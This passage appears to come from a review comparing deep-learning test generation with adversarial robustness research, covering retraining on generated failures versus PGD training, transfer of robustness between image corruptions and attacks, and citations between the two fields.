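| LeNet-1 | 98.7 (+0.1) | 90.3 (+2.4) | 0 | 97.6 (−1.1) | 91.3 (+3.4) | 19.2 |
| LeNet-4 | 98.7 (+0.1) | 90.1 (+2.3) | 0 | 96.9 (−1.7) | 88.9 (+1.1) | 9.6 |
| LeNet-5 | 98.7 (−0.3) | 91.0 (+1.1) | 0 | 97.0 (−2.0) | 90.1 (+0.2) | 30.5 |
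| VGG-16 | 10.0 (−82.8) | 9.9 (−47.4) | 10.0 | 87.8 (−5.0) | 55.9 (−1.4) | 40.9 |
| ResNet-20 | 75.4 (−16.4) | 60.5 (+1.4) | 0.1 | 86.7 (−5.0) | 57.5 (−1.7) | 36.6 |
| SADL-1 | 94.0 (+4.3) | 83.0 (+6.9) | 0 | 85.8 (−3.9) | 71.3 (−4.8) | 46.6 |
| SADL-2 | 91.6 (+3.8) | 77.7 (+5.9) | 0.1 | 81.7 (−6.1) | 66.7 (−4.8) | 44.6 |
| SADL-3 | 94.3 (+1.7) | 84.5 (+5.1) | 1.1 | 87.7 (−4.9) | 74.1 (−5.2) | 50.6 |

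Retraining on coverage-guided tests gave almost no protection against PGD. Accuracy under attack was between 0% and 1.1% on the seven networks where training worked. Training failed on VGG-16, and the network's 10% accuracy is what it would get by giving every CIFAR-10 image the same label. Its accuracy under attack is also 10%, because an attacker can't change the label if the network gives the same one for every input.

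The coverage-retrained networks did improve on DeepHunter's images, by 1.1 to 6.9 points on the same seven networks. These gains are much smaller than FuzzInsight's, and much of the difference is probably due to how the test images were selected. The original networks already classified 57% to 90% of these images correctly, whereas in the earlier comparison with PGD, DeepHunter's images caused errors in the same networks 62% to 94% of the time. The retraining test therefore probably used a general sample of altered images rather than a set of failures.

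Even the smaller gains may come partly from extra training. The three house-number networks (SADL-1, SADL-2 and SADL-3) also improved on unaltered images, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and the gap between their accuracy on these images and on DeepHunter's narrowed by only two to three points. Yan and colleagues did not train any network for longer on the original data alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement extra training would have produced by itself.

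PGD training raised accuracy under PGD on all eight networks, but accuracy on DeepHunter's images rose only slightly for the digit networks and fell by 1.4 to 5.2 points for the other five. Those five networks also lost 3.9 to 6.1 points on unaltered images. The two losses were similar on house numbers, while on CIFAR-10 the loss on DeepHunter's images was smaller. PGD training seems to have made these networks less accurate in general, without making them especially sensitive to DeepHunter's changes.

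The digit networks were also a poor example of what PGD training can do. Their accuracy under attack reached only 9.6% to 30.5%, whereas *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* had reported about 89% in 2017 with a larger network and the same limit of 0.3. Yan and colleagues say that it is hard to get adversarial training to converge. A network that resisted PGD properly might have behaved differently on DeepHunter's images.

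Yang and colleagues repeated this part of the study with more networks and two gradient attacks. Adversarial training again lowered accuracy on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024). It helped no more against changes to pixel values than against rotation and blur. They had expected it to, because the gradient attacks also change pixel values.

In the same study, retrained networks were less accurate than the originals on unaltered images (p = 0.002), whichever method had supplied the training images. Yang and colleagues see the same pattern in the tables of Yan and colleagues, but those tables only partly support this reading. PGD training lowered ordinary accuracy on all eight networks, while coverage-based retraining raised it on five. Yang and colleagues report p-values but not accuracies, so the size of the loss in their own experiment is unknown. None of their six hypotheses covers the opposite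 case, in which a network retrained on DeepHunter's images faces a gradient attack. The evidence for that half of the crossed test is in the table above.

The three-pixel classifier shows how a repair can work perfectly for one kind of change and make another worse. The original score was s = 2a − b + c − 0.5. Suppose that retraining on darkened images changes it to

s = 2a − 3b + c + 0.5

The weights now add up to zero, so changing the brightness of the whole image doesn't change the score. The seed (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) still scores 0.6, however much a tester darkens it. But an attacker who can change each pixel by ε can now lower the score by 6ε, compared with 4ε before. A change of 0.1 per pixel now brings the score to zero, where it used to take 0.15.

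### Fixed failures and new ones

The two repairs that Yan and colleagues compared also differ in when they create their training images. Retraining on generated failures uses a batch made in advance against the original weights, θ₀. In its usual form, it solves

minimise over θ: Σ J(θ, x, y) + Σ J(θ, x′, y), with every x′ made against θ₀

Adversarial training looks for the worst change again at every step, using the current weights:

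minimise over θ: Σ max J(θ, x′, y), where the maximum is over all x′ in S(x)

In practice, PGD only approximates the maximum loss. Whether training reuses stored failures or generates new ones matters because the network changes during training. Once it classifies the stored failures correctly, they no longer show where it is weak.

A pixel attack on the original three-pixel classifier, with a limit of 0.2, turns the seed into (0.4, 0.7, 0.2). This image scores −0.2, so it is a failure. Suppose that retraining on it leads to the score

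s = a + 2b + c − 1.4

Both the seed and the stored failure now score 0.6, but a new attack still works. All three weights are positive, so darkening every pixel lowers the score by 4ε, and the score reaches zero at ε = 0.15, just as it did before retraining. Adversarial training would have found the darkened image at its next step and trained on that too.

Retraining on a fixed batch of failures takes much less computation than adversarial training, because the tester runs the generator only once. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack calculates about ten extra gradients for every training step. Some methods fall between the two, such as the batch-by-batch retraining that Yang and colleagues used to compare failures with and without new coverage.

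Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020) go further in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, which introduces a tool called Sensei. In each epoch, Sensei searches for altered versions of the training images on which the current network has a high loss. The alterations include rotations, shifts and changes in brightness. Sensei searches with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and combines or alters them. The method is effectively adversarial training, with the kinds of perturbation used in testing research and a search that does not need gradients.

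The evaluation of Sensei also uses a stronger baseline than most testing studies do. Gao and colleagues compared Sensei with training on the worst of ten random changes to each image, a method that Engstrom and colleagues had used. Across 15 networks and five image datasets, Sensei improved robust accuracy over the best earlier method by 5.5% on average and by up to 11.9%. Because the baseline also trained on difficult altered images, this gain is better evidence that Sensei's search helps than a gain over an ordinary network would be. The result applies to the kinds of change that Sensei trained on and doesn't show how the networks would do under PGD.

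Some testers have retrained on adversarial examples directly. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) introduced surprise adequacy, a measure of how unusual an input is to a network. One version finds the nearest training image of the same class, comparing neuron activations rather than pixels. It then divides the distance to that image by the distance from that image to the nearest training image of another class. A high value means that the input is unlike its own class or that another class is close by.

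Their best-known result is that retraining guided by surprise can improve accuracy against adversarial examples by up to 77.5%. This is a relative improvement of one retrained network over another. A digit classifier retrained on adversarial examples from the least surprising quarter of the range got 15.60% of the adversarial images right, compared with 27.69% after retraining on examples from the whole range, a difference of about 12 percentage points. The result suggests that varied examples are more useful for retraining than similar ones, but after retraining on this fixed batch, the better network still misclassified almost three-quarters of the images.

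*RobOT* chose its retraining inputs by the gradient of the loss around them rather than by coverage. It reports a 67.02% increase in robustness to adversarial examples, 50.65% more than with DeepGini, which selects inputs on which the network is uncertain. This is a good reason to prefer loss to coverage when choosing training images. Using loss also makes testers' retraining more like adversarial training, which chooses its images by loss too.

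### A test on real photographs

Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, tested their repair on real photographs and included two of the controls that most of the other studies lack. Their tool, DESIGNATE, tests networks that label every pixel of an image, for example as "road" or "car". It works in three steps:

1. A driving simulator places a virtual car on a road and produces a map that shows which object each pixel belongs to.
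2. An image generator turns this map into a realistic street scene. The map also serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label the scene.
3. A genetic algorithm varies the car's position and direction, looking for scenes that the network labels badly and that differ from the scenes already found.

Attaoui and colleagues measured how well the network found cars by the overlap between the predicted and the true car pixels:

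overlap = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of car pixels that the network labelled correctly, FP is the number of other pixels that it labelled as car, and FN is the number of car pixels that it missed. A perfect answer scores 1.

For each method, they added up to 900 generated images to the 2,975 street photographs in the original training set and retrained the network for 100 epochs. They tested it on 500 other photographs of European streets and repeated the process ten times. In a second experiment, they used a simulator of the surface of Mars and tested the network on 966 real images from Mars, measuring the average overlap for all types of terrain.

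| Retraining data | Median overlap, cars | Median overlap, Mars |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Original data only | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Original data and weather changes | 0.84 | not tested |
| Original data and random generated scenes | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Original data and DESIGNATE's search, simulator images only | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Original data and DeepJanus's simulator images | 0.87 | 0.50 |
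| Original data and DESIGNATE's scenes | 0.90 | 0.53 |

Based on the controls, longer training on the original data accounts for 0.02 of the 0.08 gain on cars, adding random generated scenes for 0.01, and searching for difficult and varied scenes for 0.05. On Mars, longer training accounts for 0.03 of the 0.09 gain, random scenes for 0.02, and the search for 0.04. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that generated failures can be better training data than random images from the same generator.

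The search also helped with the worst cases. Before retraining, the overlap was zero on at least 5% of the street photographs. Retraining on DESIGNATE's scenes raised the 5th-percentile overlap to 0.34, while every other method in the table left it at zero.

The DESIGNATE network has a moderate overall advantage. A randomly chosen result from it is better than one from the network retrained on random scenes about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Attaoui and colleagues also report very small p-values, but they pooled the results of ten runs on the same 500 photographs. Those results are not independent, so the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

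On Mars, the gain on difficult images probably came with a loss on easy ones. The best quarter of images had an overlap of at least 0.77 before retraining and at least 0.69 afterwards. Longer training on the original data lowered this threshold further, to 0.63, so the generated scenes were not the cause.

The weather changes came from TACTIC, a tool that uses an image generator to add rain, snow, sunshine or darkness to photographs. Attaoui and colleagues applied it to 220 of the photographs they later used as the test set. This should have given TACTIC an unfair advantage, but retraining on its images did no better than training longer on the original data. One explanation is that changing the weather does not change the layout of the street, while the simulator can produce new arrangements of cars and buildings.

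These tests measure accuracy on ordinary photographs from the same collections as the training data, so they do not show how the retrained networks would perform in fog or under attack.

### Comparisons that are still missing

In these studies, retraining usually helps a network handle new images made with the same transformations, and extra images found by a good search can be more useful than random ones. The studies do not show that retraining protects a network against gradient attacks, and the best direct test found almost no protection.

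That test still can't show why the protection was missing, because Yan and colleagues changed two things at once. One repair used blur, rotation and similar changes in a fixed batch, while the other used small pixel changes and renewed them at every step. The studies above cover all four combinations, but on different networks and with different tests:

| Changes to the image | Fixed batch | Renewed during training |
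|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | Kim, Feldt and Yoo | PGD training by Yan and colleagues |
| Blur, rotation, brightness and similar changes | Coverage-based retraining by Yan and colleagues | Sensei |

Separating the two causes would require training copies of one network in all four ways, for the same number of steps. A fifth copy could train on random changes and a sixth on the original data alone. If a fixed batch of PGD examples also left accuracy under PGD near zero, the main problem would be that the batch is fixed. If those examples gave good protection, the kind of change would matter more than whether the batch is fixed.

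Neither Vekariya and colleagues nor Attaoui and colleagues report running their generator again on the retrained network. In ordinary software testing, developers rerun the fuzzer after fixing a bug, because the fix may have left similar bugs in place or created new ones. A retrained network could be checked the same way, by running the generator from new seeds with the same budget before and after retraining and comparing the share of seeds that lead to a failure.

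## Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to others?

In Yan and colleagues' experiment, retraining on coverage-guided tests gave almost no protection against PGD, and PGD training gave little protection against images from DeepHunter. Robustness researchers have studied this question directly since 2018, usually by training a network on one kind of change and testing it on another. They found that robustness often carries over between changes that affect a network in similar ways. It carries over weakly between changes that affect the network differently, and training on one can make the network less robust to the other.

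### Training on one distortion

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks from scratch to sort ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories. They trained a separate network for each of several distortions, including blur, low contrast, rotation and two kinds of noise. These networks beat human observers on the distortions they had trained on, but on other distortions they sometimes did slightly better than an ordinary network and sometimes worse.

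Robustness most clearly failed to carry over between the two kinds of noise. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. They look similar to a person, but a network trained on one performed close to chance on the other. Training on more distortions didn't help much. Two networks trained on every distortion except one kind of noise got only 11% to 14% of images with that noise right, while a network trained specifically on that noise got over 70%.

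Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, also left out one corruption at a time, using CIFAR-10, and got a much better result. Accuracy on the left-out corruption rose in 12 of 13 cases:

| Left-out corruption | Ordinary network | Network trained on the other corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 90.2% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 85.0% |
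| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 88.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 94.1% |

The set of corruptions included several kinds of noise and blur, so most left-out corruptions had similar ones in the training data. Fog and brightness had fewer, and training on the other corruptions made little difference to robustness against them.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that training on noise can help against quite different corruptions (*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*). They took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further with Gaussian noise added to half of the images. Its accuracy on the twelve non-noise corruptions in ImageNet-C rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on unaltered images barely changed (76.1% before and 75.9% after), so the gain did not come from the network becoming more accurate in general.

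Rusak and colleagues point out that the earlier study used far stronger noise. That may not be the whole explanation, since their own best setting, a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, is stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Geirhos and colleagues also turned each picture grey and cut its contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, which left much less of the object to recognise. They trained from scratch, whereas Rusak and colleagues started from a good network and kept half of the images clean.

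In a second method, Rusak and colleagues trained a small generator to produce the noise that most disrupted the current classifier, and kept updating the generator as the classifier trained. This raised accuracy on the same twelve corruptions to 47.7%, only 0.6 points more than training with ordinary Gaussian noise. When they left out training data from earlier versions of the generator, accuracy fell to 46.5%. Testers who retrain in several rounds may therefore get better results if they keep the old failures when they add new ones.

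Adversarial training, by contrast, lowered one network's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1%, with especially large losses on fog and low contrast. The adversarially trained network also got only about 60% of unaltered images right, compared with about 75% for the ordinary network, so much of the drop was probably a general loss of accuracy.

Noise training helped a little against attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.001, raising accuracy from 18.1% to 28.1%, while adversarial training reached 58.5%. But that limit is about a quarter of one brightness level, and the usual limit on CIFAR-10 is eight levels, so the result doesn't show that noise training would protect a network against attacks of the usual size.

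### Training against one or more attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, compared five types of attack. Three limit the change as measured by ℓ∞, Euclidean and ℓ1 distance respectively, where ℓ1 distance is the sum of the changes to all pixels. The fourth alters the numbers that the JPEG format uses to store an image, and the fifth smoothly warps the image. The researchers trained networks against each type at several strengths, then tested every network against 32 combinations of type and strength.

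Training against strong stretching improved accuracy against it but reduced accuracy against all the other types of change. Robustness carried over better between some other types. For example, networks trained with a Euclidean limit did slightly worse against ℓ∞ attacks than networks trained on those attacks, but better against every other type.

Kang and colleagues warn that comparing attacks at a single strength can mislead, because a weak version of one attack may be compared with a strong version of another. They recommend testing each type of attack over a range of strengths. At the weak end, a network trained against the attack should be about as accurate as an ordinary one. At the strong end, the attack should greatly reduce the accuracy of even a network trained against it, or confuse people. DeepHunter changed pixels much more than PGD did, so Yan and colleagues' comparison of the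 two lacked this kind of control.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that for some data no classifier can resist two kinds of attack at once. Its example has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean yη, where η = α/√d. A single weak feature barely predicts y, but the sum of all d predicts it well. With d = 10,000 and α = 3, η is 0.03. The sum then has a mean of 300 or −300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time.

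The two attacks exploit different features:

1. An ℓ∞ attacker takes an input from class +1 and lowers every weak feature by 2η, or 0.06 in this example. The strong feature still points to +1, but the weak ones now point to −1.
2. An ℓ1 attacker with a limit of 2 takes an input from class −1 and reverses only the strong feature. Again, the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1.

The two attacks produce inputs with exactly the same distribution but different correct labels. Any classifier is right about one group only as often as it is wrong about the other, so its error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh prove a slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ changes combined with rotations and shifts. They note that real data is much more complicated, so the proof does not show that the conflict is unavoidable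 for photographs.

Their experiments show how large it is in practice. On handwritten digits, they trained networks against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, against rotations and shifts, or against whichever of the two was worse for each image:

| Trained against | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack | Accuracy under worst rotation or shift | Accuracy when the attacker may choose either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |
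| ℓ∞ changes | 91.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Rotations and shifts | 0% | 94.6% | 0% |
| Both | 89.6% | 85.6% | 83.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the network trained on rotations and shifts also scored 0% under an ℓ∞ attack with a limit of only 4/255. These results help explain why Yan and colleagues' retrained networks had no protection against PGD. Tramèr and Boneh used adversarial training, which makes new rotations and shifts as the network changes, and still got no protection. The difference between the kinds of change is therefore enough to produce the result. Yan and colleagues used a fixed batch of failures, but renewing it would probably not have helped much.

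Training on both ℓ∞ attacks and rotations and shifts worked fairly well. On digits, accuracy was about 2 points lower under ℓ∞ attack and 9 points lower under rotations and shifts than with training on that kind alone. Training time also grows in proportion to the number of attack types. Training on both kinds doesn't fully protect a network against combined changes. When an attacker could mix a smaller rotation with a smaller pixel change, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on digits and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. A tester who retrains on fog and on rotation separately should therefore also test images that are both foggy and rotated.

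Tramèr and Boneh trained one digit network against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and Euclidean attacks together, and it seemed to resist gradient attacks of all three types. Attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to about 50%. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most pixels in a digit image are black, so a tiny change to one of them didn't change the loss, and the gradient there was zero. An attacker relying on the gradient couldn't tell that a larger change to the same pixel would work. Anyone who checks a retrained network with PGD alone could overestimate its robustness for the same reason.

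### The frequency explanation

Yin and colleagues tried to explain which kinds of robustness carry over by treating an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. Noise has much more of its energy in high frequencies than natural images do, while fog and low contrast mainly affect low frequencies. A network that averages neighbouring pixels would cancel a pattern that adds 0.1 to one pixel and subtracts 0.1 from the next, but not a brightness shift of 0.1.

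For each corruption C, they measured the share of the change that is high-frequency:

‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²

where H keeps only the high frequencies. Training on Gaussian noise and adversarial training both tended to help against corruptions with a high share and to hurt against those with a low share. These are some of the accuracies on corrupted CIFAR-10 images:

| Training | Shot noise | Glass blur | Low contrast | Fog | Average of 15 corruptions |
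|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.7% | 56.8% | 82.3% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.3% | 80.5% | 57.0% | 71.9% | 82.9% |
| Adversarial | 82.8% | 80.2% | 77.0% | 72.6% | 81.0% |
| AutoAugment | 78.3% | 76.2% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 86.1% |

Yin and colleagues trained networks with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, after removing its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair. This improved accuracy on noise, blur, contrast and fog, so a network can become more robust to both high- and low-frequency corruptions if the changes used in training are varied enough.

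The frequency explanation failed one direct test. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same average frequencies as fog and trained a network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency noise, as expected, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Two changes can therefore have the same average frequencies and still affect a network very differently. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that a network's sensitivity to different frequencies also depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

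### The similarity explanation

Some methods improve robustness by training on broad mixtures of changes. AugMix applies chains of simple operations to an image, such as shifting it or reducing the number of colours, and blends the results. In Rusak and colleagues' comparison, a network trained with AugMix correctly classified 50.4% of the images with non-noise corruptions, compared with 42.3% for the ordinary network. AugMix leaves out operations that appear in ImageNet-C, but Rusak and colleagues noticed that one of the operations it keeps looks much like JPEG compression, which is in the benchmark.

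Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, investigated whether the gains in robustness arise because the changes used in training resemble the corruptions used in testing. For example, several shifted copies of a picture blended together look like motion blur. Networks trained on blended geometric changes did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network, although none had trained on motion blur. Training on colour changes did not improve performance on motion blur.

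To measure similarity, they describe each change t by its average effect on the last hidden layer f̂ of an ordinary network:

f(t) = average over images x of [ f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x) ]

They then take a large sample A of the training changes and find the one closest to the average effect of the test corruption:

minimal sample distance = min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − average of f(c) over examples c of the corruption ‖

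Suppose the layer has two neurons and a corruption moves their outputs by (4, 0). If the training changes move them by (3, 0) and (0, 3), their distances from the corruption are 1 and 5, so the minimal sample distance is 1. The average training change is (1.5, 1.5), which is 2.9 away from the corruption. Mintun and colleagues use the closest change rather than the average because a network can learn from a small number of relevant examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise made up almost none of the mixture.

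They trained networks on all 512 combinations of nine basic image operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Part of this correlation could come from variety in general, since adding operations to the mixture tends to bring the nearest one closer to any corruption. But individual operations also had specific effects. Adding sideways shifts greatly reduced the distance to motion blur but barely changed the distance to impulse noise. The measure worked poorly for brightness.

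Mintun and colleagues also built a new set of ImageNet corruptions that were unlike those in ImageNet-C but equally hard for an ordinary network, whose error rate was about 58% on both. If training had made the networks robust in general, the gains should have been similar:

| Training method | Error reduction on ImageNet-C (points) | Error reduction on dissimilar corruptions (points) |
|---|---|---|
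| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Gaussian noise in patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Noise generator of Rusak and colleagues | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through an image-processing network and altering the network's internal values. On unfamiliar corruptions, adding noise to patches of an image lost almost all of its advantage, while AugMix kept about 60%. Robustness can therefore carry over to unfamiliar corruptions, but a score on one benchmark can greatly exaggerate it.

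### From artificial changes to real photographs

A network that copes with artificial fog and noise may still do badly on photographs from a new source. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet networks on both kinds of image. More accurate networks usually do better on new photographs too, so the group measured how much better a network f does than its ordinary accuracy predicts:

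effective robustness = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the original test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the new photographs, and β is the trend among ordinary networks. If ordinary networks with 80% accuracy on the original test set usually score 70% on the new photographs, a network with the same original accuracy that scores 72% has an effective robustness of 2 points. The same correction would be useful in retraining studies, where accuracy on altered images often rises together with accuracy on unaltered ones.

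Success on artificial changes poorly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, with correlations of 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for pixel attacks. Adversarially trained networks did better than predicted on one set of similar video frames, by 6.7 points on average. But their ordinary accuracy was so much lower that they still got fewer of these frames right than comparable networks without adversarial training. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main thing that helped, but a network trained on 300 million images still had slightly negative effective robustness.

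*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) disputes the view that training on artificial changes seldom improves robustness to other kinds. The team collected 30,000 paintings, toys, drawings and other representations of ImageNet objects. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the error rate on these from 63.9% to 53.2%, while training with simple noise lowered it only to 62.1%. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on 1,000 real blurry photographs.

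The benefits did not extend to every natural change. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on North American shopfronts and tested them on French ones, the error rate rose from 27.2% to 56.7%. AugMix reduced it only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment made it worse, as blurring or recolouring images does not reproduce the differences between North American and French shopfronts.

Mintun and colleagues suggest that similarity could explain why the two studies disagree, because artificial changes should help with photographs that differ from the training data in a similar way. This explanation fits the blurry photographs and the shopfronts, but Mintun and colleagues did not measure the distances for real photographs.

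Similarity also complicates the evidence from large pretrained models. Pretraining on about a billion Instagram images lowered one network's error rate on the paintings and toys from 57.5% to 24.2%, a much larger gain than any of the artificial changes produced. But Instagram contains many artworks, so the gain may come from training on similar pictures. For models trained on even larger collections of web images, finding a change that was absent from the training data is harder still.

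Most of these experiments used networks from before 2021, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. Researchers still use the older networks to study how machine vision differs from human vision. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (April 2026) reused the images, human answers and distortion-trained networks from a 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues. Robustness almost completely failed to transfer in the 2018 study, which now looks like an extreme case given the later successes with noise and varied mixtures. The finding that transfer depends on the kind of change has held up better, since it reappears in studies of attacks, corruptions and real photographs.

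### A prediction for retraining on generated tests

If similarity is the main factor, retraining on generated failures should help most with changes that affect the network in much the same way as those that caused the failures. It should matter little which coverage measure was used to find them. FuzzInsight's large gains fit this prediction. They carried over from one coverage measure to another, but Vekariya and colleagues retrained and tested with the same image transformations, so the gains don't show that robustness carries over between kinds of change.

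The prediction for PGD is based on Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, because minimal sample distance is not suited to attacks. This measure averages the effect of a change over many images, but an attack changes each image differently, so the effects could cancel out.

Testers may hope for more than similarity predicts. If retraining on failures repairs an underlying fault, such as relying too much on the background, it should help whenever that fault matters, even if the image changes look nothing alike. To check this, a tester could follow Mintun and colleagues' proposal to hold out whole transformations, in the same way that researchers normally hold out images:

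1. Collect a wide range of transformations and measure the distances between them with an ordinary network. Set aside some that are close to the training transformations and some that are far from them.
2. Run a test generator with only the training transformations, and retrain one copy of the network on the failures.
3. Retrain a second copy on the same number of random images made with the same transformations, whether or not the network got them wrong. Train a third for equally long on the original data alone.
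4. Test all three on new seeds with the training transformations, the close ones and the distant ones. Adjust the strengths so that the original network finds each group equally hard, and don't select the test images for errors.

The comparison between the first two copies matters most. If the copy retrained on failures does better only on the training transformations and those close to them, the generator has found useful training examples but probably hasn't produced a more general repair. If that copy also does better on the distant transformations, retraining has probably fixed a weakness that random changes did not. Attaoui and colleagues' gain over random scenes does not show which is true, because they tested on ordinary photographs.

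## How much do the two literatures cite each other?

Reference lists give some idea of whether testers come across ideas from robustness research, such as Mintun and colleagues' held-out transformations. Nobody seems to have published a count of citations between testing and adversarial robustness research. A small count is possible in one direction, from testing papers to robustness papers.

### Robustness references in six testing papers

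The count below covers six testing papers published between 2018 and 2026. It includes a reference if its subject is deliberate attacks on the inputs of a trained model, or ways to resist, detect or measure such attacks. It leaves out data poisoning, formal proofs about networks, papers from software-engineering conferences, and corruption benchmarks such as ImageNet-C. Judging the borderline cases differently might change the totals by two or three.

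| Testing paper | Year | All references | On attacks and defences | Share | Newest of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues (DeepTest) | 2018 | 87 | 30 | 34% | 2017 |
| Ma and colleagues (DeepGauge) | 2018 | 62 | 20 | 32% | 2018 |
| Yan and colleagues | 2020 | 80 | 18 | 23% | 2019 |
| *RobOT* | 2021 | 54 | 19 | 35% | 2020 |
| Vekariya and colleagues (FuzzInsight) | 2026 | 51 | 0 | 0% | none |
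| Duan and colleagues (BayesWarp) | 2026 | 48 | 4 | 8% | 2024 |

In the four older papers, 87 of 283 references (31%) are about attacks and defences. In the two papers from 2026, 4 of 99 (4%) are. Six papers that weren't randomly selected can't establish a trend, and their subjects also differ. Yan and colleagues and the RobOT team study adversarial robustness itself, whereas Vekariya and colleagues say they are interested in weather, blur and sensor noise instead.

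Testing researchers also have far more of their own work to cite than they did in 2018. Ma and colleagues cite seven papers on testing neural networks and 20 on attacks and defences, while Duan and colleagues cite 18 on testing and four on attacks and defences. But limited space can't fully explain the difference, because the RobOT team cited 19 robustness papers in a list of only 54 references.

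All four older papers cite both Goodfellow and colleagues' paper on the fast gradient sign method and Carlini and Wagner's paper on their attack, but neither of the 2026 papers cites either one. None of the six cites the 2013 paper in which Biggio and colleagues used gradients to evade malware detectors, so these testers seem to treat the subject as beginning with deep networks.

Vekariya and colleagues cite ImageNet-C, a benchmark of image corruptions, as one of three sources for their fog, blur and brightness changes, but they cite nothing on attacks. The other three papers published after the benchmark appeared in 2019 do not cite it. None of these four papers cites Gilmer and colleagues on realistic attackers, Engstrom and colleagues on rotations, or Geirhos and colleagues on training with distortions, although those studies had all appeared by the end of 2018 and concern the kinds of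 change that testers use most.

The count doesn't measure how often robustness researchers cite testers. That would require a similar count using the reference lists of robustness papers, such as those by Gilmer and colleagues and by Hendrycks and Dietterich, and the AutoAttack and RobustBench papers. It should exclude papers written before DeepXplore appeared in 2017, since the early work on adversarial examples had no neural-network test generators to cite.

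### Citing a method and running it

A long reference list may reflect only a paragraph of background. Tian and colleagues cite the most robustness papers of the six, but they run none of the attacks. Their paragraph on adversarial machine learning sorts the attacks by task: nine papers on images, two on faces, four on malware and two on text. It then cites 15 papers on defences together, remarking only that their effectiveness varies. (The count above excludes two of these, one on formal verification and one on data poisoning.)

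Ma and colleagues cite fewer papers, but they used attacks from four of them to produce the inputs for their coverage experiments: the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version, JSMA, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. They call these attacks "adversarial test generation" techniques, so they treat attacks as a kind of test generator. Yan and colleagues compared coverage-guided tools with PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack, and compared retraining with PGD training. Both groups needed to know the attacks well enough to run them, which is better evidence of contact between the fields than the number of references.

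The BayesWarp paper has the opposite problem. Duan and colleagues compare their tool with AutoAttack, yet AutoAttack is missing from their reference list, so a citation count would miss the paper's closest contact with robustness research. The four works they do cite are:

- a 2021 survey of attacks and defences
- a 2017 paper on attacking networks that choose actions, whose authors include Goodfellow and Papernot
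- a 2024 evaluation of networks under three standard attacks
- a 2022 paper on detecting adversarial examples with saliency maps

None of these introduced AutoAttack or PGD. Duan and colleagues also cite three papers for "saliency-guided adversarial methods", which make small changes to influential parts of an image. Judging by their titles, one is the paper on detecting adversarial examples, one is about making networks easier to interpret, and one is about adding colour to pictures with a generative adversarial network. In that last paper, "adversarial" refers to two networks that compete during training, not to attacks, so a count based on keywords could easily make the same mistake of treating it as research on attacks.

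### People who work in both fields

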